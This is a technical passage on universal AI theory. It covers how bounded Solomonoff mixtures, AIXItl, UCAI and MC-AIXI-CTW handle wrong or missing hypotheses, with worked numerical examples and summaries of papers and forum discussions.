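The calculation counts a program only once it has printed the whole history, so stopping it early never lets in a program that fails the exact-match test. The only error is to leave out programs that fit the history but need more time to print it, and the true environment's program may be one of them.

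## What happens when every hypothesis the agent can consider is wrong?

An agent that must act by a deadline can run only programs that are short and fast enough, and the true environment's program may be too long or too slow. AIXI avoids this problem because it considers every program. When the class of hypotheses is limited, the exact-match test and probabilistic scoring can give very different results.

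### A limit of 1,000 bits

Suppose an agent considers only programs of at most 1,000 bits. The environment follows a law that takes 200 bits to write down, except that a random 10 per cent of its one-bit observations are wrong. To pass the exact-match test, a program has to contain both the law and every error. Even the most compact list of errors needs about 0.47 bits per observation on average, so the 800 spare bits run out after about 1,700 observations.

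Some other program might fit by luck, but only for a little longer. There are fewer than 2<sup>1001</sup> programs within the limit, and each prints only one sequence. After 2,500 observations, the observed sequence typically had a probability of about 2<sup>−1,170</sup>, and the chance that any of the programs printed it is less than one in a thousand. Almost certainly, then, no program is still consistent with the observations. In that case the total weight is zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and the agent has no prediction.

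Under probabilistic scoring, a program can encode the law and a 10 per cent error rate in, say, 220 bits. Over 2,500 observations it loses about 1,170 bits of weight, while a program that predicts a fair coin loses 2,500. The noisy program never gives probability zero to anything that happens, so it stays in the mixture indefinitely.

This does not contradict the equivalence of the two rules, which holds for programs of unlimited length. The length limit covers both the instructions and the random bits in the sum over programs, but only the instructions in the weighted sum over distributions. The noisy law needs about two random bits per observation, so its typical programs exceed 1,000 bits after about 390 observations, and the sum over programs loses most of that law's weight. The two sums would agree again if both limited only the instructions.

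The same problem came up in a forum discussion of Lucius Bushnaq's post *Proof idea*, which sketches an argument that Bayesian learning on certain neural networks is a form of Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory. A reader objected that Solomonoff's method gives zero weight to any program that has made a wrong prediction, so a bounded version might have no candidates left. Bushnaq answered that his programs output probabilities, and admitted that he had not realised how much the proof might depend on this. He later replaced the sketch, which he said contained many mistakes, with a finished version. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025), the finished version, derives error bounds for a bounded form of Solomonoff induction.

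### Hutter's limited mixture

Hutter had already used probabilistic hypotheses when he limited AIXI's mixture in his 2007 chapter. With *l* as the limit on length and *t* as the limit on computing time, his definition is

$$\xi^{tl}(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n})\;:=\;\sum_{\rho\,:\,\ell(\rho)\le l,\;t(\rho)\le t}2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n})$$

Each ρ is a semimeasure over percepts, so the scoring is probabilistic. The mixture also avoids the halting problem, because a program that has produced no output after *t* steps has timed out, whether or not it would have produced output later.

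Hutter assumes that some hypothesis within the limits matches the true environment or approximates it accurately enough. He finds this plausible for many problems of predicting sequences, minimising functions and classifying examples. It is less plausible for the chemistry of biomolecules or for a game against a strong opponent, whose play may be hard to calculate.

Evaluating the mixture for one history takes on the order of 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t* steps, because there are about 2<sup>*l*</sup> programs to run. Planning requires an evaluation for every possible future. With *A* possible actions, *E* possible percepts and a horizon of *h* cycles, the computing time per cycle is of the order

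$$A^h\,E^h\,2^l\,t$$

With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of 20 cycles, there are about 10<sup>12</sup> possible futures. A length limit of 1,000 bits multiplies the work by about 10<sup>301</sup>.

Hutter accepts the same factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup> in AIXItl. His main complaint is that the mixture agent is compared with a weak one, which already knows the right ρ but plans by working through every possible future. That agent needs *A<sup>h</sup>E<sup>h</sup>t* steps, so the mixture agent can match it by running 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as long. In chess, a player that searches by brute force in a reasonable time is very poor, so even without the factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup>, the mixture agent would be guaranteed to beat only poor players. The comparison does not cover strong chess programs, which take shortcuts in their search.

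The agents in this comparison also restart their calculations in every cycle, without reusing earlier results. Hutter doubts that any AI system of practical interest works this way. He therefore gave up limiting the sum over hypotheses and searched over policies instead, which led to AIXItl.

### Where the weight goes when no hypothesis is true

Statisticians call a class of hypotheses misspecified if it does not contain the true distribution. Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not cover this case, but one step of its proof still works. The mixture is never smaller than any of its members multiplied by that member's prior weight, so

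$$-\log_2\xi^{tl}(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n})\;\le\;-\log_2\rho(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n})\;+\;\ell(\rho)$$

The left side is the mixture's log-loss. Each percept adds the logarithm of one over the probability the mixture gave it, so unlikely percepts add more. The inequality holds for every history and every member ρ, whatever produced the percepts. In the 1,000-bit example, the mixture's loss can never exceed the 220-bit noisy law's loss by more than 220 bits. Bushnaq's comments on *Proof idea* include a similar bound, in which the best predictor within the limits replaces the truth.

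Weight shifts toward whichever of two hypotheses has the smaller log-loss. If one hypothesis in a finite class has a clearly smaller average loss than the others, it eventually gets nearly all the weight. Statisticians call this hypothesis the Kullback–Leibler projection of the truth onto the class, and *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) states that Bayesian and other model-based methods will identify it under misspecification.

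The hypothesis with the smallest log-loss may still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and an agent earns a reward for each correct guess. Its only two hypotheses put the chance of heads at 45 per cent and 95 per cent. The first loses about 1.07 bits per flip on average, and the second about 1.35, because it loses 4.3 bits on each tail. If the two start with equal weight, the first typically has about 300 million times the second's weight after 100 flips. The agent then guesses tails every time and is right 30 per cent of the time, whereas under the second hypothesis it would have guessed heads and been right 70 per cent of the time.

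Log-loss penalises overconfidence severely. In the 1,000-bit example, where 10 per cent of observations are errors, a hypothesis that contains the correct law but puts the error rate at one in a million loses about 2 bits per observation, twice as much as a fair coin. The coin overtakes this hypothesis even though the hypothesis gets 90 per cent of the observations right. The same happens to any version of the law that puts the error rate below about one in a thousand.

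The weights may also never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses put the chance of heads at 20 and 80 per cent. Each head multiplies the weight of the second relative to the first by four, and each tail divides it by four. After 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails differ by about 8 on average, and a difference of 8 corresponds to a weight ratio of about 65,000 to one. At most times the agent is nearly certain of one of the two false hypotheses, but which one it favours keeps changing. Equal weights would give the correct prediction of 50 per cent, but Bayes' rule does not keep them equal.

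With a richer class of hypotheses, the posterior may never converge to the hypothesis closest to the truth, even if that hypothesis starts with substantial weight. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* constructs a simple classification problem in which this happens with probability one. The bound on log-loss allows this because a mixture of poor hypotheses can predict better than the best single one, as an equally weighted mixture would have done for the fair coin.

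*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports a similar failure in simulations of linear regression, which fits a line or surface to data. The hypotheses assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, but in the data its size varied. As the data accumulated, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models. The paper's remedy is to raise each probability in Bayes' rule to a power between zero and one, called the learning rate, which is chosen from the data. With a learning rate of ½, a percept to which a hypothesis gave a one-in-a-million probability divides that hypothesis's weight by a thousand instead of a million. A hypothesis that gave the percept probability zero still loses all its weight at any positive learning rate, since zero to any positive power is zero.

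### How much inaccuracy to tolerate

Another approach is to choose a single theory and decide in advance how many errors to tolerate. Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), in *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, analyse this for an agent that predicts one bit per period and wants to be right as often as possible. Each theory predicts a bit in each period and assumes the same known error rate ε, below one half. In the long run, the true theory is therefore right in a fraction 1 − ε of periods, and no agent can do better.

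If the agent accepts only the theories that fit best, it eventually discards the true one, because some other theory always matches every past observation, including the errors. The agent then keeps switching from one perfect fit to the next. The obvious remedy is to keep every theory that has been right at least as often as some threshold γ. With an error rate of 10 per cent, a threshold of 95 per cent still eventually excludes the true theory, but a threshold of 85 per cent keeps it.

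A lenient threshold alone does not help, because countless false theories also pass it, and they disagree about the next observation. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that an agent that chooses among the passing theories without bias is right only half the time. The agent must also rank theories before seeing any data, for example by preferring simpler ones, so that only finitely many rank ahead of any given theory. Gilboa and Samuelson call this ranking subjective because it does not depend on the data.

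Even with a ranking, the agent can do much worse than chance. In one example, several theories at the top of the ranking take turns predicting the less likely outcome. The theory that does so is always the highest-ranked one above the threshold, which is the one the agent uses. Meanwhile, the others predict the more likely outcome and improve their records. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the agent is right only 10 per cent of the time.

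The agent can solve this by preferring theories that have consistently stayed above the threshold to those that are above it only now. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that its success rate then approaches 1 − ε as the threshold rises towards 1 − ε and the agent ignores more of the early periods, when records are short. The agent can set the threshold without knowing the error rate, because if it finds that a given threshold would make it switch theories endlessly, it can infer that the threshold is too high.

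A probabilistic mixture needs no such threshold. It can contain the same law with many different error rates, and weight shifts towards the rate that best fits the data. Even a hypothesis that is wrong half the time keeps its weight as long as no other hypothesis predicts better.

Gilboa and Samuelson also consider the case where no theory on the agent's list is true. Their agent guesses at random whenever its success rate falls clearly below one half. This guarantees a success rate of about 50 per cent in any deterministic environment, and the agent still succeeds in the environments on its list. They also show that for every computable method of choosing theories, there is a computable environment in which the method does no better than chance. The environment calculates what the agent will predict and then does the opposite, so it has to contain a working copy of the agent's method.

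### An agent inside its own world

A real agent is always part of its environment, even when no hostile copy is involved. In their paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a video game player, who sees the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this kind of agent with one made of the same pieces as the rest of its environment.

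The main obstacle to such an agent's having a true hypothesis is the time needed to run the program, not its length. A short program might generate a whole world with the agent in it. But to predict its next percept by exact simulation, the agent would have to simulate its own calculation, including this simulation, before the calculation was finished. In Hutter's limited mixture, each hypothesis gets *t* steps, while the agent needs at least 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t* steps to use them all, so no hypothesis can simulate the agent step by step within its time limit. AIXI has a similar problem, even though it has no limits on time or program length. Its hypotheses are easier to compute than AIXI itself, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI.

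More computing power does not close the gap between an agent and its environment. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a finite part of an unbounded computation, such as a pattern on the infinite grid of Conway's Game of Life (a simple set of rules that can carry out any computation). In this model, the environment always has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent is. They conclude that the agent should keep adapting rather than settle on one fixed solution.

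Commenters on *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a 2014 LessWrong post, debated how much this matters for AIXI. The post describes a hypothetical game in which AIXItl controls a robot that can win only by changing its own program. The robot loses if AIXItl's output goes only to the motors, because it then cannot change its program. If the output can overwrite the program, the resulting agent is no longer AIXItl, and the proofs about AIXItl may not apply to it.

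One commenter proposed getting around this by running AIXItl on a virtual machine and making each of its actions a new program for the robot. Each program would have to finish, leave a stored backup of AIXItl untouched, and reload that backup at the end. The commenter thought this would still be AIXItl, because it would receive observations and choose actions as before.

Another commenter argued that Solomonoff induction could learn a great deal about the robot's own hardware, since the camera and motors obey computable physics. The post's author did not object to the method of updating, and he granted that an agent could find a good computable approximation to the universe it is part of, though never a perfect model. He worried that AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory matched its calculations and still make no effort to protect the memory from a cosmic ray, because it plans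 as if it will go on choosing actions by the same rule whatever happens to the hardware. The commenter came to accept that there was a boundary here, since a hypothesis receives each action as an input. Even a detailed simulation of the robot therefore does not work out the next action from the simulated circuits.

The obvious repair is to let hypotheses predict actions too. Joint AIXI does this, but, as described earlier, some sequences of actions make its predictor fail even in a very simple environment. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. They prove that rescaling the predictor's probabilities to sum to one lets it learn any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions are, but they doubt that this result extends to random environments.

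Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further and define intelligence for an agent whose environment computes it and can modify it. Wyeth and Hutter think that the most extreme version, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape, covers all the problems of embeddedness. But they are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

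They prefer instead to add the missing worlds to the class of hypotheses. Their approach gives hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. An agent with this oracle is no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so those hypotheses can include a world that contains the agent.

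*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on this construction. The hypotheses are now whole universes, each of which predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The paper proves that if the other agents are of the same kind, the true universe is among these hypotheses, a condition called the grain of truth. The predictions then converge on the true probabilities. The agent's own choices also become evidence about the world. If it plays against an exact copy of itself, its decision to cooperate is evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

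A program can approximate a suitable reflective oracle in the limit, so these agents can act on provisional answers. But the oracle-based version of AIXI still assumes unbounded computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter regard as a serious limitation.

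## What does AIXItl search over, and what does it throw away?

AIXItl limits the length and running time of policies, not hypotheses. It is often described as AIXI with the long and slow hypotheses left out, including in Katayama's *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2019), but that description fits Hutter's limited mixture instead.

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) comes closer. It roughly summarises AIXItl as searching all programs within the limits for the shortest one that maximises expected reward. But AIXItl can't pick that program directly, because no general method can calculate a policy's expected reward under AIXI's mixture. Most of Hutter's construction is there to get around this problem.

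### Claims and valid approximations

In cycle *k*, the value of a policy *p* is the reward it would collect from each environment program that fits the history, weighted by that program's prior weight:

$$V^{p\xi}_{km}\;:=\;\sum_{q\,\in\,Q_k}2^{-\ell(q)}\;V^{pq}_{km}$$

*Q<sub>k</sub>* is the same consistent set as before. Approximating this sum by brute force takes far too long, so Hutter has the policies estimate it. In every cycle, each policy program has *t* steps to output an action and a number *w<sub>k</sub>*, called the claim, which is an estimate of the policy's own value.

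Unchecked claims would be useless, because a very short program could print an enormous number in every cycle and always win. AIXItl therefore admits only valid approximations. A policy *p* is a valid approximation, written VA(*p*), if

$$w^p_k\;\le\;V^{p\xi}_{km}\qquad\text{in every cycle }k\text{ and after every possible history}$$

In the earlier choice between left and right, left was worth 0.125 and right about 0.28. A policy that goes right may claim any value up to that. If it only has time to run the 4-bit program, it can safely claim 0.19, because the programs it has not run can only add to the total. A claim of 0.3 would make the policy invalid, and so would a single excessive claim after some other history, even if that history never occurs.

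Like AIXI's action rule, these values leave out the denominator in Bayes' rule, so they shrink as the history rules out programs.

Hutter fixes a formal logic, with axioms and rules of inference, in which VA(*p*) is a formula, and admits a policy only if the logic proves that formula. Running a policy can't show that it is valid, because its claim would have to be compared, for every possible history, with a value that nobody can calculate. A proof can cover all histories at once, and a computer can check it line by line.

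Some policies are easy to prove valid. Hutter suggests a program that tries to verify its own claim in each cycle and claims 0 if it fails. The proof only has to show that the program always makes this check. A claim of 0 is safe as long as rewards are never negative, an assumption that Katayama notes only AIXItl needs.

### The nine steps

The algorithm has a third limit, *l<sub>P</sub>*, on the length of proofs. Hutter gives it in nine steps:

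1. Write out every bit string of length *l<sub>P</sub>* and read it as a proof. Keep every program *p* for which one of the strings proves VA(*p*).
2. Drop every program longer than *l* bits.
3. Modify the remaining programs so that any program still running after *t* steps in a cycle stops, with a claim of 0 and an arbitrary action.
4. Start the first cycle.
5. Run every remaining program on the history, reusing its work from earlier cycles.
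6. Find the program with the highest claim.
7. Take that program's action.
8. Receive the next percept.
9. Start the next cycle at step 5.

The first three steps happen only once. Here is an invented run with three policies that have passed them. Each cell gives a policy's claim and its proposed action:

| Policy | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, left | 0.10, left | 0.02, left |
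| B | 0.20, right | 0 (out of time) | 0.06, right |
| C | 0.05, left | 0.15, right | 0.04, left |
| AIXItl follows | A | C | B |

B would have gone right in cycle 1, when the agent went left, and it ran out of time in cycle 2. It still decides the action in cycle 3, because AIXItl compares only the current claims.

### What AIXItl discards, and when

AIXItl makes all its permanent removals before the first action. Step 1 removes every policy that has no proof of validity within *l<sub>P</sub>* bits. If the logic proves only true statements, this removes every policy that would ever claim too much. It also removes some valid policies, because their proofs are too long or the logic can't prove them valid at all. Step 2 removes the policies that are too long. After that, a policy can lose a cycle by running out of time or by claiming less than another policy, but it stays in the search.

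When AIXI's rule is written as a comparison of whole policies, it considers only those that agree with the agent's past actions. Hutter calls the others inconsistent. AIXI loses nothing by ignoring them, because for every inconsistent policy there is a consistent one that outputs the past actions from a list and then continues as the original would.

The list of past actions may not fit within a length limit. If there are two possible actions, a list of 200 arbitrary actions takes about 200 bits, so adding it to a 90-bit policy would bring the total to about 290 bits, over a limit of 100. Hutter therefore keeps inconsistent policies in the search, since any of them may become the best one later. Each policy receives the agent's real actions along with the percepts, so it can propose how to continue from a history it would not have produced.

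AIXItl keeps an inconsistent policy, meaning one that would have acted differently, but an inconsistent hypothesis, meaning one that has output a wrong percept, drops out of *Q<sub>k</sub>* for good. AIXItl never stores *Q<sub>k</sub>* or calculates the weights of the programs in it, but the set determines the highest value that a valid policy can output for itself.

Suppose that in the earlier example with four programs, each percept is also the reward, and cycle 3 is the agent's last. By then only "repeat" and "switch" remain, with a combined weight of 3/64, and both return the agent's cycle 3 action as the percept. A policy's claimed value may therefore be at most 3/64 if it takes action 1, and at most 0 if it takes action 0.

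A policy that bases its claims on "always 1", which the percept in cycle 2 ruled out, can be valid only if it takes the history into account. It might run "always 1" on the past actions, compare the output with the percepts, and count the program's 8/64 only if everything matches. The policy then performs the exact-match test, and the proof of validity confirms that it does so correctly. AIXItl never compares an old claim with the reward that followed.

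The sum over *Q<sub>k</sub>* has no limit on length or time, so a policy can count hypotheses it could never run. Hutter's example is a short, slow program for the digits of π and a longer, faster program that prints the same digits. If the slow one is 50 bits long, the fast one is 90, and only the slow one exceeds the time limit *t*, then the limited mixture includes only the fast one, with a weight of 2<sup>−90</sup>. Under AIXItl, a policy can run the fast program and, given a proof that the two are equivalent, also count the slow program's weight of 2<sup>−50</sup>, which is about a trillion times larger.

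A policy can treat a noisy law in a similar way. It can multiply the weight of the law's instructions by the probability that the law gave to the history, which gives the same total as running the law with every possible setting of the random bits.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Hutter calls a policy *p* "effectively more or equally intelligent" than *p*′ if its claim is at least as high as that of *p*′ in every cycle and after every history. He proves that AIXItl is, in this sense, at least as intelligent as every policy that has at most *l* bits, needs at most *t* steps per cycle, and has a proof of validity of at most *l<sub>P</sub>* bits. This follows directly because AIXItl adopts the highest claim in each cycle.

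The theorem ranks policies by the reward they can justify claiming, which may differ from the reward they would earn. If the policy that goes right in the earlier example can justify a claim of only 0.1, while the one that goes left claims its full 0.125, AIXItl goes left, although going right is worth more than twice as much. The theorem is therefore much narrower than Hutter's rough summary, which is that if some or all AI problems have a computable solution, AIXItl is such a solution.

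A strong chess program normally outputs moves without stating a bound on its expected reward under AIXI's mixture. Adding a claim of 0 to every move would make the program valid, but AIXItl would then prefer any policy with a positive claim. Hutter admits that some policies may produce good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them. He doubts that producing a good action can be completely separate from justifying it above a certain level of complexity, but grants that the justification might not translate into an estimate of value.

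Another difficulty is that a claim is based on the agent continuing to follow the same policy, but AIXItl may switch to a different one in the next cycle. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game, which is usually hard. He expects few problems when the agent's life consists of loosely connected episodes, because it is easy to replace a player with a better one between games.

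Because AIXItl can switch policies between cycles, the highest claim can be correct for the policy that makes it but false for AIXItl itself. Suppose policy A plants a crop in cycle 1 and harvests it in cycle 2, and correctly claims 0.5 in cycle 1. AIXItl follows it. In cycle 2, A claims 0, which is always allowed, and policy B claims 0.01 for doing something else. AIXItl switches to B and loses the harvest. Both policies are valid, because validity doesn't require a policy's claims to agree from one cycle to the next.

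The values used to check the claims also depend on AIXI's prior, so if a dogmatic prior makes doing nothing look best, valid claims reflect the same bias.

In his short account of December 2000, Hutter stated that AIXItl's behaviour converges to AIXI's as the limits grow. In 2007 he wrote only that he expected this "in some sense". His argument uses a procedure that approximates AIXI's value from below. Stopping the procedure after *i* steps and claiming the value reached so far gives a provably valid policy, whose claims approach the highest possible value as *i* grows. The policy with the highest claim is worth at least what it claims, so its value comes just as close to the optimum.

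Even when AIXItl's value is close to AIXI's, it may choose a different action. If AIXItl's action always settled on AIXI's, AIXI would be limit-computable, and the results about ties in *On the Computability of AIXI* give reason to doubt that. The argument also requires all three limits to grow, and it doesn't bound how far AIXItl falls short of AIXI when they are fixed.

### The cost

In each cycle, AIXItl may have to run about 2<sup>*l*</sup> programs for *t* steps each, so the time per cycle is on the order of 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t*. If programs are limited to 100 bits and a million steps, this is about 10<sup>36</sup> steps. A computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action.

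Unlike the limited mixture, AIXItl does not have to multiply this by the number of possible futures, because each policy does its own planning within its *t* steps and can take shortcuts.

The setup takes far more steps than the cycles. It has to check 2<sup>*l<sub>P</sub>*</sup> strings, and each check takes on the order of *l<sub>P</sub>*² steps. For proofs of 1,000 bits, this comes to about 10<sup>307</sup> steps, as many as in 10<sup>271</sup> of the cycles above. A limit of 1,000 bits is very low, because it allows only about 125 characters of text, and a proof of VA(*p*) has to state the formula, which contains the whole program *p*. Hutter expects the necessary proof length to be much greater than *l*.

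AIXItl's own program is short, since it consists of a fixed procedure and the three limits. It still isn't one of its own candidates, because it needs far more than *t* steps per cycle.

Hutter suggested in 2000 that a direct implementation might succeed at least in toy environments. In 2007 he called it possible "at best" in such environments, and thought that removing the factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup> while keeping universality would almost certainly be very difficult. He had avoided that factor in other work, but with a method that took even longer to set up.

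### The button game

Proofs also affect which hypotheses can influence AIXItl's choices. The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a game that uses SHA-512, a function that turns any input into a string of 512 bits called its hash. Calculating a hash is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given hash.

In each round, the agent sees a 512-bit string *h* and presses button 0 or 1. Whichever it presses, it then sees a 256-bit string *s* whose hash is *h*. Button 1 also pays a dollar. The strings don't affect the reward, so the agent should always press 1.

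Suppose the agent has played ten rounds and sees a new string *h*. Three kinds of hypothesis fit the history, and the main difference between them is how many bits they need for the strings:

| Hypothesis | Bits for the strings | What it takes to confirm the match |
|---|---|---|
| Every *h* is the hash of a random *s* | 11 × 256 = 2,816 | Finding the new *s* |
| The first ten are hashes, the new *h* is random | 10 × 256 + 512 = 3,072, plus a few to mark the round | Running the program |
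| All the strings are random | 10 × 768 + 512 = 8,192 | Running the program |

AIXI gives the first kind at least 2<sup>256</sup> times the weight of the second. These programs have paid a dollar for button 1 in every round so far, and the simplest ones continue to do so. The post's author expects AIXI to press 1 most of the time, but says that this is intuition and not a proof. (The post also has AIXI's hypotheses predict the buttons, which adds a cost for irregular choices. In AIXI itself they receive the actions as input, so this cost does not arise.)

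Under AIXItl, a policy can count the first kind only if it can prove that the new *h* is the hash of some *s*. Almost no 512-bit string is the hash of a 256-bit string, so no general fact guarantees that such an *s* exists, and finding it by trial could take up to 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. A policy that cannot find *s* in time has to base its claim on programs that treat the new round as an exception. That claim is valid but leaves out nearly all of the policy's value.

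The post's author then considers a program in which the new *h* is random and the reward is reversed, so that pressing button 0 earns the reward. This program seems more complicated than the version with the normal reward, but it could be shorter in the language of the universal machine. In that case AIXItl might press 0 in every round. When *s* appears, it shows that the round was not an exception, but the same problem recurs in the next round with a new *h*.

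One commenter objected that the strings have nothing to do with the reward, so if AIXItl failed here, it would also fail in a game where *h* and *s* were random noise. The author replied that if you could somehow tell that the new *h* was not a hash, you would conclude the game had changed and might change your strategy. The author thinks AIXItl treats its failure to find a proof as if it had learned that the new *h* was not a hash.

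The table supports the author. In a game of pure noise, the third hypothesis is the natural one because it requires no exception and a policy can confirm it by running the program. In the button game, after ten rounds, it needs over 5,000 more bits than the second hypothesis, so it has almost no effect on the claims.

But the argument doesn't show that AIXItl presses 0. Every program that fits the history must reward button 1 in the first ten rounds. Continuing that rule normally takes no extra instruction, while reversing it does, so on most ordinary machines AIXItl would probably press 1. It would press 0 only if the universal machine happened to make the reversal shorter to encode.

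The argument does show that AIXItl stops becoming more confident in a rule that keeps working, though "incapable of learning" is too strong a description. Normally, a program that reverses the reward in round 1,000,000 needs about 20 bits to specify that round, so a sudden change becomes less plausible the longer the game lasts. In the button game, the program already has to specify the round to print the new *h*, so reversing the reward takes only a few more bits, however many rounds have passed.

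The author attributes the problem to AIXItl's poor handling of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent already knows but take too long to work out. After ten hashes, it is reasonable to guess that the eleventh string is also a hash, but AIXItl can use that guess only if it can prove it.

Hutter discusses a similar case, a message encrypted with a public key. The rule for decrypting it is short, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it, but finding the key's factors takes enormous computation. He notes that AIXItl could in theory find the factors once, during setup, and then decrypt easily. But each round of the button game brings a new string, so a single long calculation would not be enough.

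### A variant without the length limit

Katayama's UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI), first presented in 2018, goes back to weighing hypotheses. Like AIXI, it sums over all environment programs that reproduce the history exactly, with no limit on their length. But it requires the programs to be written in a language in which every program is certain to produce its next percept, such as a typed lambda calculus, a notation for functions whose rules exclude endless loops.

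Programs that stop producing output therefore can't occur. To test a hypothesis, you run it on the past actions and compare its output with the percepts, and the test always ends in a pass or a fail. Infinitely many programs remain untested at any time, but their total weight is known and can be made as small as you like. Because rewards are bounded, the untested programs can change the value of an action by only a limited amount. Katayama proves that the value of every action is computable to any desired precision.

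In the earlier choice between left and right, the values differ by about 0.156. If no reward can be higher than 3, the untested programs cannot change the choice once their total weight is below 0.052. UCAI can then stop without running the longer programs.

Exact ties would still keep the calculation going forever. Katayama avoids them by reducing each program's prior weight by a tiny random fraction, for example at most 2<sup>−64</sup>. Two actions then have exactly equal values with probability zero, so the choice of action is computable with probability one. It may still take very long, because actions that were tied before the adjustment now differ by so little that UCAI has to calculate their values to at least 64 binary digits. If there is a deadline, UCAI can choose at random among the actions it cannot yet tell apart.

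UCAI's mixture, like any computable mixture, leaves out some computable environments. Katayama argues that this matters little, because a real environment doesn't need to finish an arbitrarily long calculation within one cycle and can spread it over many, as a physical machine with a tape would.

The claim in Katayama's title, that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl, relies on the common description of AIXItl. The paper compares UCAI's hypotheses with Turing machines of limited length that must finish within a time limit, which are the hypotheses of Hutter's limited mixture. UCAI covers more environments than those machines do. But AIXItl's claims can draw on environment programs of any length and running time, including some that UCAI's language can't express, so the comparison does not settle which agent is more powerful.

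UCAI eliminates a program after one wrong percept, just as AIXI does. UCAI doesn't limit program length, so it never runs out of hypotheses. Some program that prints the past percepts from a list always fits, though its weight shrinks as the list grows.

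## What do working approximations do with wrong hypotheses?

An agent that runs on a real computer can't sum over all programs, so its designers choose a smaller class of hypotheses. The agent is then no longer universal, though it may keep a guarantee for the environments in its class. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that if the data are repeatedly the opposite of what the agent predicts, its log-loss can exceed a rival predictor's by an amount that grows without limit, even though the rival takes about as long to compute.

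The main example is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (2010) present in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. The agent's hypotheses are prediction suffix trees. It averages over them with context tree weighting (CTW) and plans by sampling possible futures at random.

### Prediction suffix trees

The agent writes all actions, observations and rewards as bits, and a prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit of this history from the bits just before it. You start at the tree's root and follow the branch for the latest bit, then the branch for the bit before that, and so on until you reach a leaf. The leaf holds the probability that the next bit is 1.

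One tree in the paper has three leaves. If the latest bit is 1, that bit alone determines the leaf. If it is 0, the leaf also depends on the bit before it. After 1110, the latest bit is 0 and the one before it is 1, so the leaf gives the next bit a 30 per cent chance of being 1. Like AIXI's hypotheses, the trees take the agent's actions as input but don't predict them.

A tree of depth *D* bases its predictions on at most the last *D* bits, so the class of these trees is far narrower than the class of all programs. A short program can print the binary digits of π, but as far as anyone knows, the last few dozen digits don't help to predict the next one, so a tree of that depth can't do better than chance.

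The prior favours small trees. To encode a tree's shape, you go through its nodes from the root and write 1 for a node that branches and 0 for a leaf. You omit the 0 for leaves at the maximum depth, since they can't branch. If the maximum depth is 3, the three-leaf tree has the five-bit code 10100 and so a prior weight of 2<sup>−5</sup>, or 1/32. A tree with only a root has the code 0 and a weight of ½. These codes form a prefix code, and the weights of all trees add up to exactly one.

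### The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate

The agent has to learn the probabilities at the leaves from data. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed a leaf's context so far, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimate is

$$\Pr(\text{next bit}=1)\;=\;\frac{b+\frac12}{a+b+1}$$

The formula adds half a 0 and half a 1 to the observed counts. After ten 1s and no 0s, the probability that the next bit is 0 is 0.5/11, or about 4.5 per cent. After a thousand 1s and no 0s, that probability falls to about 0.05 per cent, but it never reaches zero.

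Every tree therefore gives every possible history a positive probability, so no tree ever loses all its weight. If a 0 arrives after the ten 1s, Bayes' rule multiplies the tree's weight by 1/22 before normalization, whereas the weight of a program that prints only 1s would fall to zero and stay there.

This caution makes the agent's predictions worse when the rule really is deterministic. Multiplied together, the KT estimates give a run of a thousand 1s a probability of about 1.8 per cent, which is a loss of 5.8 bits compared with a program that prints only 1s.

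### Averaging over every tree

The number of trees grows very fast with the maximum depth. There are 2 trees of depth at most 1, 5 of depth at most 2, 26 of depth at most 3 and 458,330 of depth at most 5. At a maximum depth of 10, the number has 182 digits. The experiments used maximum depths from 32 to 96.

CTW computes the sum over all these trees without visiting them one by one. It keeps a single full binary tree, the context tree, in which every node counts the 0s and 1s that have followed its context. Each node *n* then gets a weighted probability:

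$$P_w^{n}\;=\;\begin{cases}\text{KT}(n) & \text{at depth }D\\[4pt] \tfrac12\,\text{KT}(n)+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

KT(*n*) is the probability that the KT estimate gives to all the bits counted at the node, and *n*0 and *n*1 are its two children. A suffix tree can either have a leaf at a node or branch there. The formula gives each option a weight of ½, which matches the one bit the code uses for the choice. When all the products are multiplied out, the value at the root is an exact Bayesian mixture, because it is the sum over all suffix trees of each tree's prior weight times the probability it gave to the data.

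A new bit changes the counts only along one path from the root to the maximum depth, which is 97 nodes for a depth of 96. The time per update grows linearly with the depth and doesn't depend on how long the agent has been running.

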